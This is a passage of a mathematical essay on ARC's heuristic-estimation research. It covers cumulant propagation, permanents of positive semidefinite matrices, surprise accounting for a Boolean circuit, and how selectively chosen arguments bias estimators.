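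The limit cannot be improved. Let X equal √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and 0 otherwise. X matches all the tracked cumulants, and its sixth cumulant is exactly 9,094.

Unlike Cov(X, Z), κ₆ has no upper limit and no natural middle value. Maximum entropy does not supply a value either, because no distribution that fits the tracked values has the most entropy. The standard Gaussian is the only distribution with the most entropy for variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 0, so it does not fit. Distributions that do fit can come as close to its entropy as we like. For example, we can take a nearly standard Gaussian and, with a probability of one in a million, replace its value with one close to 100 or −100. These rare values add only about 0.01 to the variance, but they add 100 to the fourth moment and a million to the sixth. As we make them rarer and more extreme, with small adjustments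 to keep κ₄ at 100, the entropy approaches the Gaussian's and κ₆ grows without bound. Christiano and colleagues do not think a reasonable algorithm could be based on a guess of infinity.

Tracking κ₆ as well would only move the problem to higher cumulants. A theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz published in 1939 implies that if all of a distribution's cumulants exist, infinitely many of them are nonzero unless the distribution is a constant or a Gaussian. A constant has no nonzero cumulants beyond its mean, and a Gaussian has none beyond its variance.

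The original theorem states that a characteristic function, E[e^{itX}], cannot be the exponential of a polynomial of degree above two. The cumulants are the series coefficients of this function's logarithm. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the statement about cumulants also requires showing that the logarithm equals its series, even when all cumulants beyond some order are zero. This holds because the moments grow slowly enough when only finitely many cumulants are nonzero.

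Amoretti and Brattan show that setting untracked cumulants to zero can make a reconstructed probability density negative. With a variance of 1, a fourth cumulant of −1.2 and zeros everywhere else, the density is negative when the variable is between about 3.0 and 4.5 in absolute value. The uniform distribution from −√3 to √3 has both tracked values, but its sixth cumulant is about 6.9, not zero.

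The theorem allows any particular cumulant to be zero. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) studies how many consecutive cumulants of a non-Gaussian variable can be zero. Estimates from a finite list can also still be accurate. If π contains the correct values of all cumulants up to order four, they determine the mean of any polynomial of degree up to four exactly. The default matters for quantities of higher degree.

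With several variables, the maximum entropy guess can also be hard to compute. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables but not κ(X₁, …, X₆). Christiano and colleagues find that a maximum entropy distribution does exist in this case, but they know of no way to approximate the guess it implies in time polynomial in the number of variables.

### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

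An estimator might avoid inferring missing moments altogether, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a test in which the missing items are terms of a sum, and chose the permanent. The permanent of an n × n matrix A is a sum of n! products, one for each choice of n entries with exactly one in each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with some signs reversed. An argument π is a set of these choices, and the estimator adds up their products and counts all the others as zero.

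If A is positive semidefinite, its permanent is never negative, but a sum of only some of its terms can be. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else has permanent 1.5. The diagonal contributes 1, the three permutations that swap two columns contribute 1/4 each, and the two that rotate all three columns contribute −1/8 each. An argument that includes only those last two terms gives −0.25.

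The example is close to cumulant propagation. If X₁, …, Xₙ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix A, then E[(X₁…Xₙ)²] is the sum that defines the permanent of A, but with each term multiplied by 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of cycles in the permutation. (The 2022 paper gives the factor as 2ᶜ, which is wrong even for n = 1.) For complex Gaussian variables, the mean of |X₁…Xₙ|² is exactly the permanent.

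Here the missing quantity is the sum of up to n! products. All the covariances are known, so completing the matrix does not help. Christiano and colleagues have a better estimator for one special case, in which the listed permutations give the same result in whatever order they are applied. In that case, they can build variables whose pairwise correlations are the listed terms and apply maximum entropy to those. They did not see how to extend this to other lists.

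Complexity theory limits how good any general repair can be. According to *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (2016), computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard even for positive definite matrices, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. When Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, the best approximation they knew of, from *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017), was accurate to within a factor of about 4.84ⁿ.

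Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024) later proved, in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices*, that it is NP-hard to guarantee any factor below e^{γn}, or about 1.78ⁿ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Anari and Ebrahimnejad (2026), in *Optimal e^{(γ+o(1))n}-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices*, matched this limit with an algorithm that the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro found. The algorithm searches for a covariance matrix that maximizes an expression with an entropy term, so it too relies on the Gaussian being the maximum entropy distribution.

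Even the optimal guarantee is weak, since 1.78ⁿ is about three trillion for a 50 × 50 matrix. However, the hardness result concerns the worst case, and ARC wants a reasonable guess, not a guarantee. The new algorithm is not what ARC was looking for either, because it takes only the matrix as input and cannot revise its answer when someone points out particular terms.

### Clipping, ignoring and tracking everything

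The easiest way to fix a negative estimate is to replace it with 0 whenever someone proves that the quantity is a square. Christiano and colleagues reject this as highly unsatisfying. It discards everything that went into the estimate and returns the lowest value a square can have. It also breaks linearity. In the three-variable example, the estimates for the separate terms of (X − 2Y + Z)² still add up to −1.2 after the estimate for the whole changes to 0. To make them agree, Cov(X, Z) would have to be 0.6, which is below its lowest possible value.

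An estimator could also ignore the correlations that lead to trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0 and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. Setting all other cumulants to zero gives an estimate of 1 for E[ABCD], while an estimator that ignores the covariances returns 0. Christiano and colleagues object that the covariances are good evidence about E[ABCD], even if arguments of this type sometimes lead to absurd results. They suspect that an estimator would have to discard essentially everything if it discarded every type of argument that sometimes leads to absurd results.

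The objection to tracking everything is that it is slow. Christiano and colleagues expect some readers to accept the polynomial slowdown for covariances, but for higher moments they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Maximum entropy is the best repair where it works. It is quick when the tracked covariances form a tree and slower for other sets, and in the example with κ₄ = 100 no maximum entropy distribution exists. This is a reason to prefer tracking a set of covariances that forms a tree, since it gives a fast and consistent rule for everything omitted, which a longer list may not.

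By the end of the prize in 2023, ARC had instead weakened its requirement. It dropped its hope that G(vᵀAAᵀv | π) would be non-negative for every v at once, partly because of the prize and partly because of a result by Eric Neyman, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Neyman showed that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other conditions and also guarantee G(f(x) | π) ≥ 0 whenever π proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x. P = PP would make all problems of counting solutions easy. ARC now asks only that the estimate be non-negative once π also includes a proof for the particular v or x in question.

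In the three-variable example, the estimator may therefore keep Cov(X, Z) at 0 until someone points out that (X − 2Y + Z)² is a square. If it then raises the covariance only to 0.6, the minimum required, its estimate for (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is still −0.04, and correcting that requires another proof. Under this weaker requirement, π must contain proofs about particular squares as well as a list of correlations.

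## A Boolean circuit that always outputs true: measuring an explanation in bits

Suppose a circuit with n binary inputs outputs 1 on every input. We can prove this by running the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept such a proof as an explanation but call it a bad one, and their reason leads to a first criterion for comparing arguments.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If we presume that the 2ⁿ outputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that they are all 1 is 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which is 2ⁿ bits of surprise. (The 2022 paper gives the probability as 2⁻ⁿ, which would be right for n outputs.) The exhaustive proof checks the 2ⁿ outputs one at a time without explaining why any of them is 1, so it replaces one coincidence of 2ⁿ bits with 2ⁿ coincidences of one bit each.

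To capture this, Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an argument π for a statement φ by

log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of the argument. The first term rises towards zero as π makes φ more probable, and the second charges for π. With logarithms to base 2, the empty argument scores −2ⁿ − 0 and the exhaustive proof scores 0 − 2ⁿ, so they tie. The score resembles the Bayesian rule of adding a hypothesis's log prior probability to the log probability it gives the data. Christiano and colleagues do not defend the exact form. What they want to add up is the coincidences in an argument, and length is only a rough measure of those.

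### The bill for ARC's circuit

In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applied the idea to a small example. It replaces length with a count of coincidences and reverses the sign, so that a low total is good:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures, in bits, how much must be true of the circuit for the explanation to fit it. The second measures how surprising the circuit's behaviour remains given the explanation. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves, though length and tightness have no common unit.

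The circuit has two halves that take the same eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs through three layers of AND and OR gates (four gates, then two, then one), and a final gate combines the two halves. Any gate input may have a NOT on it. The gates and NOTs look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the bill is 256 bits. ARC then builds up an explanation in three steps:

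1. The last gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time.
2. The NOTs follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the same place in the bottom half, and the two inputs of the last gate form a pair as well, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs at the circuit's inputs, exactly one member has a NOT. In the other seven, both have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits.
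3. The gates also follow a pattern. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs, so this costs 7 bits.

By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B). The patterns therefore make the bottom half the negation of the top half, and the OR of anything and its negation is TRUE.

| Facts noticed | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Bits left over 256 inputs | Total |
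|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT pattern | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the gate pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to specify and saves 15.08, so by itself it barely lowers the total. The gate pattern by itself would raise the total to 114.25 bits, because if the NOTs at the last gate are unknown, the two halves are as likely to agree as to disagree. Together, the two patterns save 84 bits.

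Adding the NOT pairs one at a time would also look like a mistake at first. Connecting one of the circuit's inputs to the last gate takes four pairs, which together add 4 bits and remove 1.92, so the total rises from 107.25 to 109.33. The three covariances in the arithmetic circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) likewise had an effect only together.

### The correlation between the halves

The figure of 0.78125 comes from carrying a correlation forward layer by layer, much as covariance propagation does. Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. Let A and B be the inputs of a gate in the top half, and let A′ and B′ be their counterparts in the bottom half, with E[AA′] = E[BB′] = −r. The gates are then simple formulas:

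A OR B = (1 + A + B − AB)/2

A AND B = (−1 + A + B + AB)/2

The mean product of the top and bottom gates' outputs is −(1 + r)²/4 if one gate is an AND and the other an OR, and (1 − r)²/4 if both are the same type. Until someone notices the gate pattern, the two cases are equally likely and their average is −r/2, so the correlation halves in size at each layer.

At the circuit's inputs, r is −1. Different gates keep it at −1 and matching gates bring it to 0, so the average is −0.5. ARC gives this as the rough reason for the halving and leaves the precise argument to the reader. In the next layer, different gates give −0.5625 and matching gates give 0.0625, which average to −0.25, again half the previous value.

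| Pair of inputs to | NOT pattern only | NOT and gate patterns |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of gates | −1 | −1 |
| Second layer | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third layer | −0.25 | −1 |
| Last gate | −0.125 | −1 |

The last gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE, which has probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so it outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. Once the explanation includes the gate pattern, only the first case, −(1 + r)²/4, can occur. This case maps r = −1 to −1 at every layer, so the halves are never both FALSE.

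### How low the total can go

ARC uses how the circuit was built to judge whether further structure could bring the total below 23 bits. Its author chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copied and negated that half, and joined the two with an OR. There was nothing more to find unless the construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by luck. ARC generalizes this into a test that compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

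The layout leaves 45 binary choices, which are the type of each of the 15 gates and whether to put a NOT in each of 30 places. The explanation fixes 23 of these choices, so one in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) circuits with this layout fits the pattern.

But a circuit can always output TRUE without fitting the pattern. For example, (NOT a OR NOT b) OR (a OR b) is always TRUE, although its two halves use the same type of gate. We can calculate how common such circuits are. Let p be the probability that two counterparts, one from each half, are never FALSE together when the gates and NOTs are random. At the circuit's inputs, p is 1/2. For the outputs of a pair of gates, there are three cases:

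- If both gates are ORs, one of the two pairs of inputs has to have the property, which has probability 2p − p².
- If one gate is an OR and the other an AND, both pairs have to have it, which has probability p².
- If both gates are ANDs, their outputs can always be FALSE together.

Averaging over the four equally likely combinations of gates gives (2p + p²)/4. Over three layers, p falls from 0.5 to 0.3125, then 0.181, then 0.098. The last gate must also be an OR, so about 4.9% of circuits with this layout always output TRUE.

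This gives a much smaller total of 4.3 bits. Noticing the last gate still takes one bit, and the remaining surprise is log₂(1/0.098), or 3.3 bits. ARC's figure for the same observation is much higher, at 107.25 bits, because it treats the 256 outputs as independent, although the same 45 choices determine all of them.

The 4.3-bit explanation scores better than the 23-bit one under ARC's formula, but it is worse for ARC's purposes. It leaves the claim at a probability of 10% and leaves out the fact that one half is the negation of the other. A low total means that little coincidence is left to account for, but the argument may still have missed the mechanism at work in this particular circuit.

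Christiano and colleagues had earlier suggested a different standard for how low the total should be. They think it plausible that every true statement φ has an argument π for which |π| − log G(φ | π) is less than |φ| plus a constant, where |φ| is the length of the statement in bits, with an extra allowance if someone has also given arguments against φ. There are at most 2ᵏ statements of length k. If each had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being true, we would expect about one to be true by luck, so an argument can leave k bits of surprise unexplained, but not many more. Describing ARC's circuit takes about 45 bits. Ignoring the constant, totals of 256 and 107 are therefore too high, and 23 is acceptable.

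On this view, an explanation can be inelegant. If a network has memorized a set of facts, ARC counts a lookup table as a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total. The best explanation also doesn't have to be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that no explanation will do better than treating the output as random.

ARC also compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models that adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. The criterion is used to choose a model for a set of data, whereas surprise accounting scores explanations of a given model, here the circuit. Given the circuit's 256 outputs as data, a method for choosing models would pick the rule "output TRUE whatever the input", which is simpler than the circuit but doesn't explain it.

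### Three ways to charge for an argument

The 23 bits can be read as a description length, the number of bits it takes to write the argument down. ARC's explanation consists of 23 answers to yes-or-no questions: one about the last gate, 15 about pairs of NOTs and seven about pairs of gates.

These bits can also be read as an information gain, which measures how much the argument raises the probability of the actual circuit. By default, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each input has a NOT with probability 1/2. Noticing that the last gate is an OR raises the probability of that gate from 1/2 to 1, a gain of one bit. The gate pattern leaves two of the four equally likely combinations for a pair of gates, so the probability of the actual combination rises from 1/4 to 1/2, also a gain of one bit. The same is true of each pair of NOTs, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

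The two measures agree because both answers to every question were equally likely. If three quarters of gates were ANDs by default, noticing that the last gate was an OR would gain two bits, but recording it as a plain yes-or-no answer would still take one bit. A code that gave longer descriptions to less likely answers would restore the agreement.

Both measures depend on a choice of default, and no principle determines which default is correct. ARC considers only AND and OR gates. If XOR gates were equally likely, noticing the OR would take 1.58 bits. ARC also leaves out the 3.9 bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates the observation concerns. And it treats the matching layout of the two halves as given. If the eight inputs entered the bottom half in a random order, there would be 315 essentially different arrangements, and noticing that the halves matched would add 8.3 bits.

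Even the description length is ambiguous for a list of covariances. The argument for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) contained three of the circuit's 21 pairs. Counting entries gives a length of 3. Recording whether each pair is included takes 21 bits, and specifying one of the 1,330 possible sets of three takes 10.4 bits.

A different difficulty with information gain is that it is unclear how many runs to count when an argument concerns the values passing through a network. Suppose two nodes are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Tracking that covariance instead of treating the nodes as independent gains an average of 1.2 bits per run of the circuit, or about 1,200 bits over 1,000 runs. In ARC's example, the argument concerns the gates, so we count its bits only once.

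The second half of the total, the remaining surprise, has the same problem. A network with continuous inputs has no fixed number of cases corresponding to the 256. And if the estimator returns only a number, such as an average output, there is no probability from which to calculate the surprise.

The third option is to count computation, meaning the number of operations the estimator performs when it uses the argument. Checking ARC's circuit exhaustively takes 256 runs of 15 gates, or 3,840 gate evaluations. Checking the patterns takes about 23 small steps, one for each fact. The gap widens quickly with size, and a circuit with 64 inputs and the same layout would have 191 facts to check but need about 18 billion billion runs for an exhaustive check.

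### Information hidden in the estimator

The main objection to the first two measures is that they count bits only for π and none for the estimator. Suppose an estimator accepts a single switch. It makes the default guess when the switch is off, and runs the circuit on all 256 inputs and returns the right answer when the switch is on. The argument "on" is one bit long and leaves no surprise, so it scores 1, far better than ARC's 23. Information gain also counts one bit if both settings were equally likely by default.

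This trick is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice. In ARC's example, specifying the NOT pattern takes 15 bits, but the rule that halves the correlation adds none because the estimator supplies it. The same problem arises in covariance propagation. One estimator might take a yes or no for each of the 21 pairs, and another might take a single yes or no for including every covariance. When every covariance is included, both estimators do the same calculation and return the same number, but the description length is 21 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

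Adding the number of operations, suitably weighted, to the number of bits deals well with both cases. The two versions of covariance propagation get the same total because they do the same computation. ARC's explanation takes 23 bits and about 23 operations, while the switch that runs every input takes 1 bit and 3,840 operations. ARC's explanation therefore has the lower total as long as each operation counts as more than about 0.006 bits. In a larger circuit, it would have the lower total under almost any weighting. But someone has to choose the weight, because the framework doesn't specify how many operations equal one bit.

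Penalizing computation does not prevent an estimator from using an answer worked out in advance. If its program contains the entry "this circuit always outputs TRUE", looking it up takes one operation. To prevent this, we could penalize the length of the program or fix the estimator before anyone chooses the circuit. The 2022 definition suggests the second remedy, because it requires one efficient program that works on many problems, and no such program could store an answer for each of the 2⁴⁵ circuits with this layout. But a fixed estimator may still contain general knowledge about circuits, and there is no rule for how much of it belongs in π.

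Measuring computation also doesn't help with the 4.3-bit explanation above, which takes only a few operations and contains no stored facts about this circuit. Computation is therefore the most useful of the three measures for comparing different estimators, but it is not enough to determine which argument explains more. ARC's later work on networks instead compares an estimate's error with the error of sampling with the same amount of computation.

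There is no agreed formula for the quality of an explanation. In October 2024, ARC still described surprise accounting as informal, with many details missing. In his June 2026 post, the ARC researcher described compression as the current best guess for how to convey structure to an estimator. He drew on Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set in which the string is a typical member.

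For ARC's circuit, a short program can describe the set of circuits whose bottom half negates the top half, and 22 more bits then specify one circuit in that set. Specifying it without the pattern takes 45 bits, so the saving is the same 23 bits, minus the length of the program.

A compressed description can also take a lot of computation to unpack. The researcher's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely, but recovering the network from that description means repeating the training. He suggested that an argument might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run. He called these ideas half-baked and wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

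## A sum of signed terms: how selected arguments mislead

A longer list of correct correlations can give a worse estimate than a shorter one. Take four variables y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄, each with variance 1. Let Cov(y₁, y₂) = 0.5 and Cov(y₃, y₄) = −0.5, and let the other covariances be 0. The variance of y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ is then

4 + 2(0.5) + 2(−0.5) = 4.

Suppose the estimator always uses the four variances, and π lists the covariances it computes as well.

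| Pairs in π | Estimated variance of the sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| (y₁, y₂) | 5 | +1 |
| (y₃, y₄) | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 0 |

Either pair makes the estimate worse when it is the only one in π. The maximum entropy rule doesn't help, because it also gives 0 for the missing covariances. A negative estimate for a square shows that something is missing, but an estimate of 5 doesn't look wrong, because a sum of four such variables could easily have that variance.

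The error grows with the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs of this kind, half of them positive and half negative, the true variance is 2,000. Counting only the positive covariances gives 2,500, and counting only the negative ones gives 1,500. A list of a neural network's components could mislead in the same way if it left out the ones that lower the output.

### Why estimates do not steadily improve

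Christiano and colleagues considered requiring every new argument ρ to bring the estimate at least as close to the truth as before:

|G(X | π, ρ) − X| ≤ |G(X | π) − X|.

They call this property monotonic improvement, and they left it off their list because they expect even an ideal estimator to violate it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

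The proof still improves the estimate on average. If B and C are fair coins, the estimate gets better in three cases out of four, and the mean squared error falls from 3 to 2. This average improvement is no longer assured if someone looks at all three values before deciding which to reveal.

Arguments can pull in different directions even when nobody is trying to mislead. The 2022 paper estimates the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive integers, and then corrects the estimate four times:

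| Consideration | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence only | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b ≤ a | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions, so only solutions without a common factor count | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums a⁴ + b⁴ are both more common at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

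There is no solution, so the last two corrections, although sound, moved the estimate away from the truth. Presenting only those two would give about 4.4%, and presenting only the other two would give 1.4%.

### A series with random signs

In Appendix E of their paper, Christiano and colleagues use sums to examine how far such selection can go. Each term contains an unknown value f(x), equal to +1 or −1. The estimator assigns f(x) an expected value of 0 until an argument computes it, so its estimate is the total of the terms computed so far.

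The true total of a million terms, each +1 or −1, will usually be within about 2,000 of zero. Someone who presents only the +1s can raise the estimate to about 500,000. Someone else then has to compute a large fraction of the remaining terms to bring it back down.

A sampler would do even worse, since it would estimate the total at a million after seeing 1,000 selected +1s. Christiano and colleagues point out that a sampler's estimate depends on whether the examples are representative, while a deductive estimate depends only on these terms being in the sum. Each selected term can therefore bias a deductive estimate only by a limited amount, but these errors still add up.

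For an infinite sum there is no limit at all. Let

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where s is between 1/2 and 1. If the signs are random, the mean of X² is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x. This is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is finite with probability 1. But the positive terms by themselves add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms π already contains, someone can add enough positive ones to push the estimate as high as they like, or enough negative ones to push it as low as they like.

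When s = 2/3, X has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The 150,000 or so positive terms among roughly the first 300,000 are enough to raise the estimate to 100.

### Debate and provable bounds

An obvious remedy is to let two people argue, one trying to raise the estimate and the other trying to lower it. They take turns presenting one term, and each does best by choosing the remaining term that moves the estimate furthest in their direction.

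This works for the series above. After k turns each, the debaters have together covered roughly the first 2k terms, so the estimate is close to the sum of those terms and approaches X.

It fails if the values are lopsided. Suppose f(x) is +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its mean is still 0. After k turns, the debater arguing for a high value has reached about x = 3k, because only a third of the terms are positive. The other debater has reached only about x = 1.5k. Together they have presented every term up to 1.5k, which add up to roughly X, but only the positive terms between 1.5k and 3k. When s = 2/3, these extra positive terms add up to about 0.6 times the cube root of k, which is 6 after 1,000 turns each and 60 after a million. The estimate therefore grows without limit as k increases, even though X is finite.

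The debate counts turns, but a +2 term moves the estimate further than a −1 term at a similar position, so cancelling k positive terms takes about 2k negative ones. The same imbalance affects the previous section's standard for explanations, which sets the allowance for arguments against a statement equal to their length. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this allowance fully deals with selection.

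An estimate of X may never settle down, even given a proof that X lies within certain limits. Christiano and colleagues construct an example from the series with random signs and s = 2/3, counting any total above 1 as 1 and any total below −1 as −1. It is easy to prove that the result is always between −1 and 1. Suppose someone presents terms that add up to −100. The remaining terms have a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so they are very unlikely to make up the difference, and the estimate should be close to −1. Someone else can then present positive terms until the total passes 100, and the estimate should be close to 1. Neither side ever runs out of terms, so the estimate can swing between the two limits forever.

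The bound keeps the error below 2, but for a quantity between −1 and 1 that is hardly a restriction.

### The reply: selection is evidence

Christiano and colleagues still regard G(X | π) as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. When somebody may have done so, a reader also needs beliefs about how that person chose them. For example, if we know that someone searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. An estimator that receives only the arguments cannot use that evidence.

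They also think the problem is confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. The series above converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel. If the absolute values of the terms had a finite sum, no selection of terms could push the estimate beyond that sum. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some similar condition would make estimates converge in general, but they could not say how to define it, and they were disappointed that a provable bound is not enough.

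Christiano and colleagues want a convincing heuristic argument to have a formal version π such that the estimate stays close to the same value whatever other arguments anyone adds, including misleading ones. How close it must stay depends on the problem. For the question of whether SHA-256 ever outputs all zeros, it is easy to find arguments that change the probability for a single input by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. If cherry-picking could also upset estimates of ordinary quantities, this goal would be impossible, and they say the whole project would be called into question.

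The suggestion that ordinary quantities are safe is a conjecture, and it concerns only eventual convergence, as the first example in this section shows. The quantity in that example is a well-behaved sum of four variables. Its estimate settles at 4 once π contains both pairs, but a selected list can mislead before then.

### Unpredictable errors

If someone tells us that they will reveal only positive terms, we can predict that our estimate will rise. A Bayesian who expected new evidence to raise an estimate would raise it now. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* starts from the idea that a good heuristic estimator should likewise leave no predictable pattern in its errors. Christiano and his four co-authors call this the principle of unpredictable errors.

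Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. The natural estimate without any calculation is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. The true sum is 78.

The first formal version of the principle, iterated estimation, is the condition G(G(X | π, ρ) | π) = G(X | π) from the first section. In the example, an estimator that has only the digit of √101 must give 90.5 as its estimate of the answer it will produce once it also has the digit of √102. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate it could already have made. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of that other estimate would improve the result.

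Neither condition protects against selection. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and an argument that reveals only those gives an estimate of 109.5. Revealing only the other eleven gives 58.5. Both estimates are further from the true sum of 78 than the original guess of 90. The conditions require the estimator not to anticipate what an unseen argument contains, but they don't account for why someone supplied it.

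An estimator could also satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that recognizes questions about its own estimates and returns the current estimate, so satisfying the condition would not be evidence about its other answers. The conditions are hard to use in designing an estimator, too, since even the simplest case involves an estimate of the estimator's own output.

### Accuracy

The second formal version avoids this by replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average. Choose a probability distribution over problems, and let W be some quantity that is easy to compute for each problem. The estimator is accurate with respect to W if

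E[(X − G(X | π))W] = 0,

where the mean is over the problems. With W = 1, this says that the errors average to zero. With W equal to the estimate itself, it says that multiplying every estimate by the same constant would not reduce the mean squared error.

For example, let X = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normals, and suppose the estimate is 3b. The error, 2a, averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimate meets both of those conditions. But the mean of 2a × a is 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a to the estimate would make it equal to X.

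Accuracy also restricts how an estimator can combine arguments. If two arguments lead to different estimates, the error of the combined estimate has to be uncorrelated with both estimates. Linear regression achieves this by giving each estimate a weight that depends on how the two vary with X and with each other. The 2024 paper tests on two problems whether this is practical.

#### Products of jointly normal variables

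If Z₁, …, Zₙ are jointly normal with mean 0, the mean of their product is a sum over all the ways of dividing them into pairs. For four variables it is

Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

Six variables give 15 such products, and twenty give about 655 million. An argument is a list of some of these products, and its estimate is their sum. In the test, each covariance between two different variables is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the variances are large enough to make the covariance matrix valid.

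Any list that someone fixes before seeing the covariances passes the basic tests, because its errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with the estimate. This is because two different products always differ in at least one covariance, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so the products are uncorrelated. Each product has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared error equals the number of products left out, and adding a product to the list lowers it by 1.

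If someone sees the covariances first, this no longer holds. We can work out the effect for six variables:

| Products in π | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| About half, chosen by tossing coins | 7.5 |
| The positive ones, also about half | 24.4 |
| All 15 | 0 |

The two middle lists have the same average length, and every product in them is correct. Compared with having no list, one halves the error and the other increases it by 62%.

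Accuracy becomes difficult when an estimator has to combine two arguments. An argument can cover many products without writing each one out. For instance, it can divide 40 variables into ten groups of four and cover all 59,049 ways of pairing them within the groups by multiplying ten short sums. Combining two such arguments by regression requires counting the products they share, which Christiano and his co-authors prove is #P-hard. They conjecture that no other efficient method gives an accurate combination either.

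The estimator can approximate the count by drawing random pairings from one argument and checking how many also belong to the other. But this method becomes slow when the arguments are nearly the same, and it can take exponential time if two very large sets differ by a single pairing. Whether a better approximation exists is an open question.

#### Permanents

The second test uses the permanent, which the 2022 paper used to study missing terms. Here the arguments are three rough estimates, each based on a different presumption of independence. One uses only the matrix's row sums, another only its column sums, and the third only the total of all its entries.

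Regression can combine these three estimates accurately over matrices with independent standard normal entries. But it gives the third estimate a negative weight, which leads to absurd results for some matrices. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere has a permanent of 0, but the combined estimate is about −2.5, which is impossible for a matrix with no negative entries.

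For such matrices there is a more natural combination:

(row estimate × column estimate) / total estimate.

The multiplicative combination starts from the total estimate, multiplies it by one correction for the rows and another for the columns, and is never negative. But it is not accurate over any natural distribution that Christiano and his co-authors know of, because accuracy concerns what an estimator should add, and this combination multiplies. They could not find a natural way to make an estimate both accurate and never negative.

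They rejected accuracy as a formal version of the principle, partly because of the two tests. They describe the arbitrary choice of distribution as perhaps its greatest limitation. A heuristic estimator is supposed to give a best guess about one particular quantity, and nothing about that quantity determines which other problems to average over. They still believe some formal version of the principle should hold, but had none to propose.

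### When is one tracked set better than another?

A selected list can be longer and still less accurate, so neither length nor the truth of its entries makes one list better than another. A close estimate is not enough either. In the example with four variables, the empty list and the full list, which contains both pairs, each give the correct variance of 4. But adding one pair to the empty list changes the estimate to 5 or 3, while adding any other covariance to the full list changes nothing. This stability under further arguments, which Christiano and colleagues ask for in convincing cases, is a reason to prefer the full list. Checking for it, however, requires knowing what the list leaves out.

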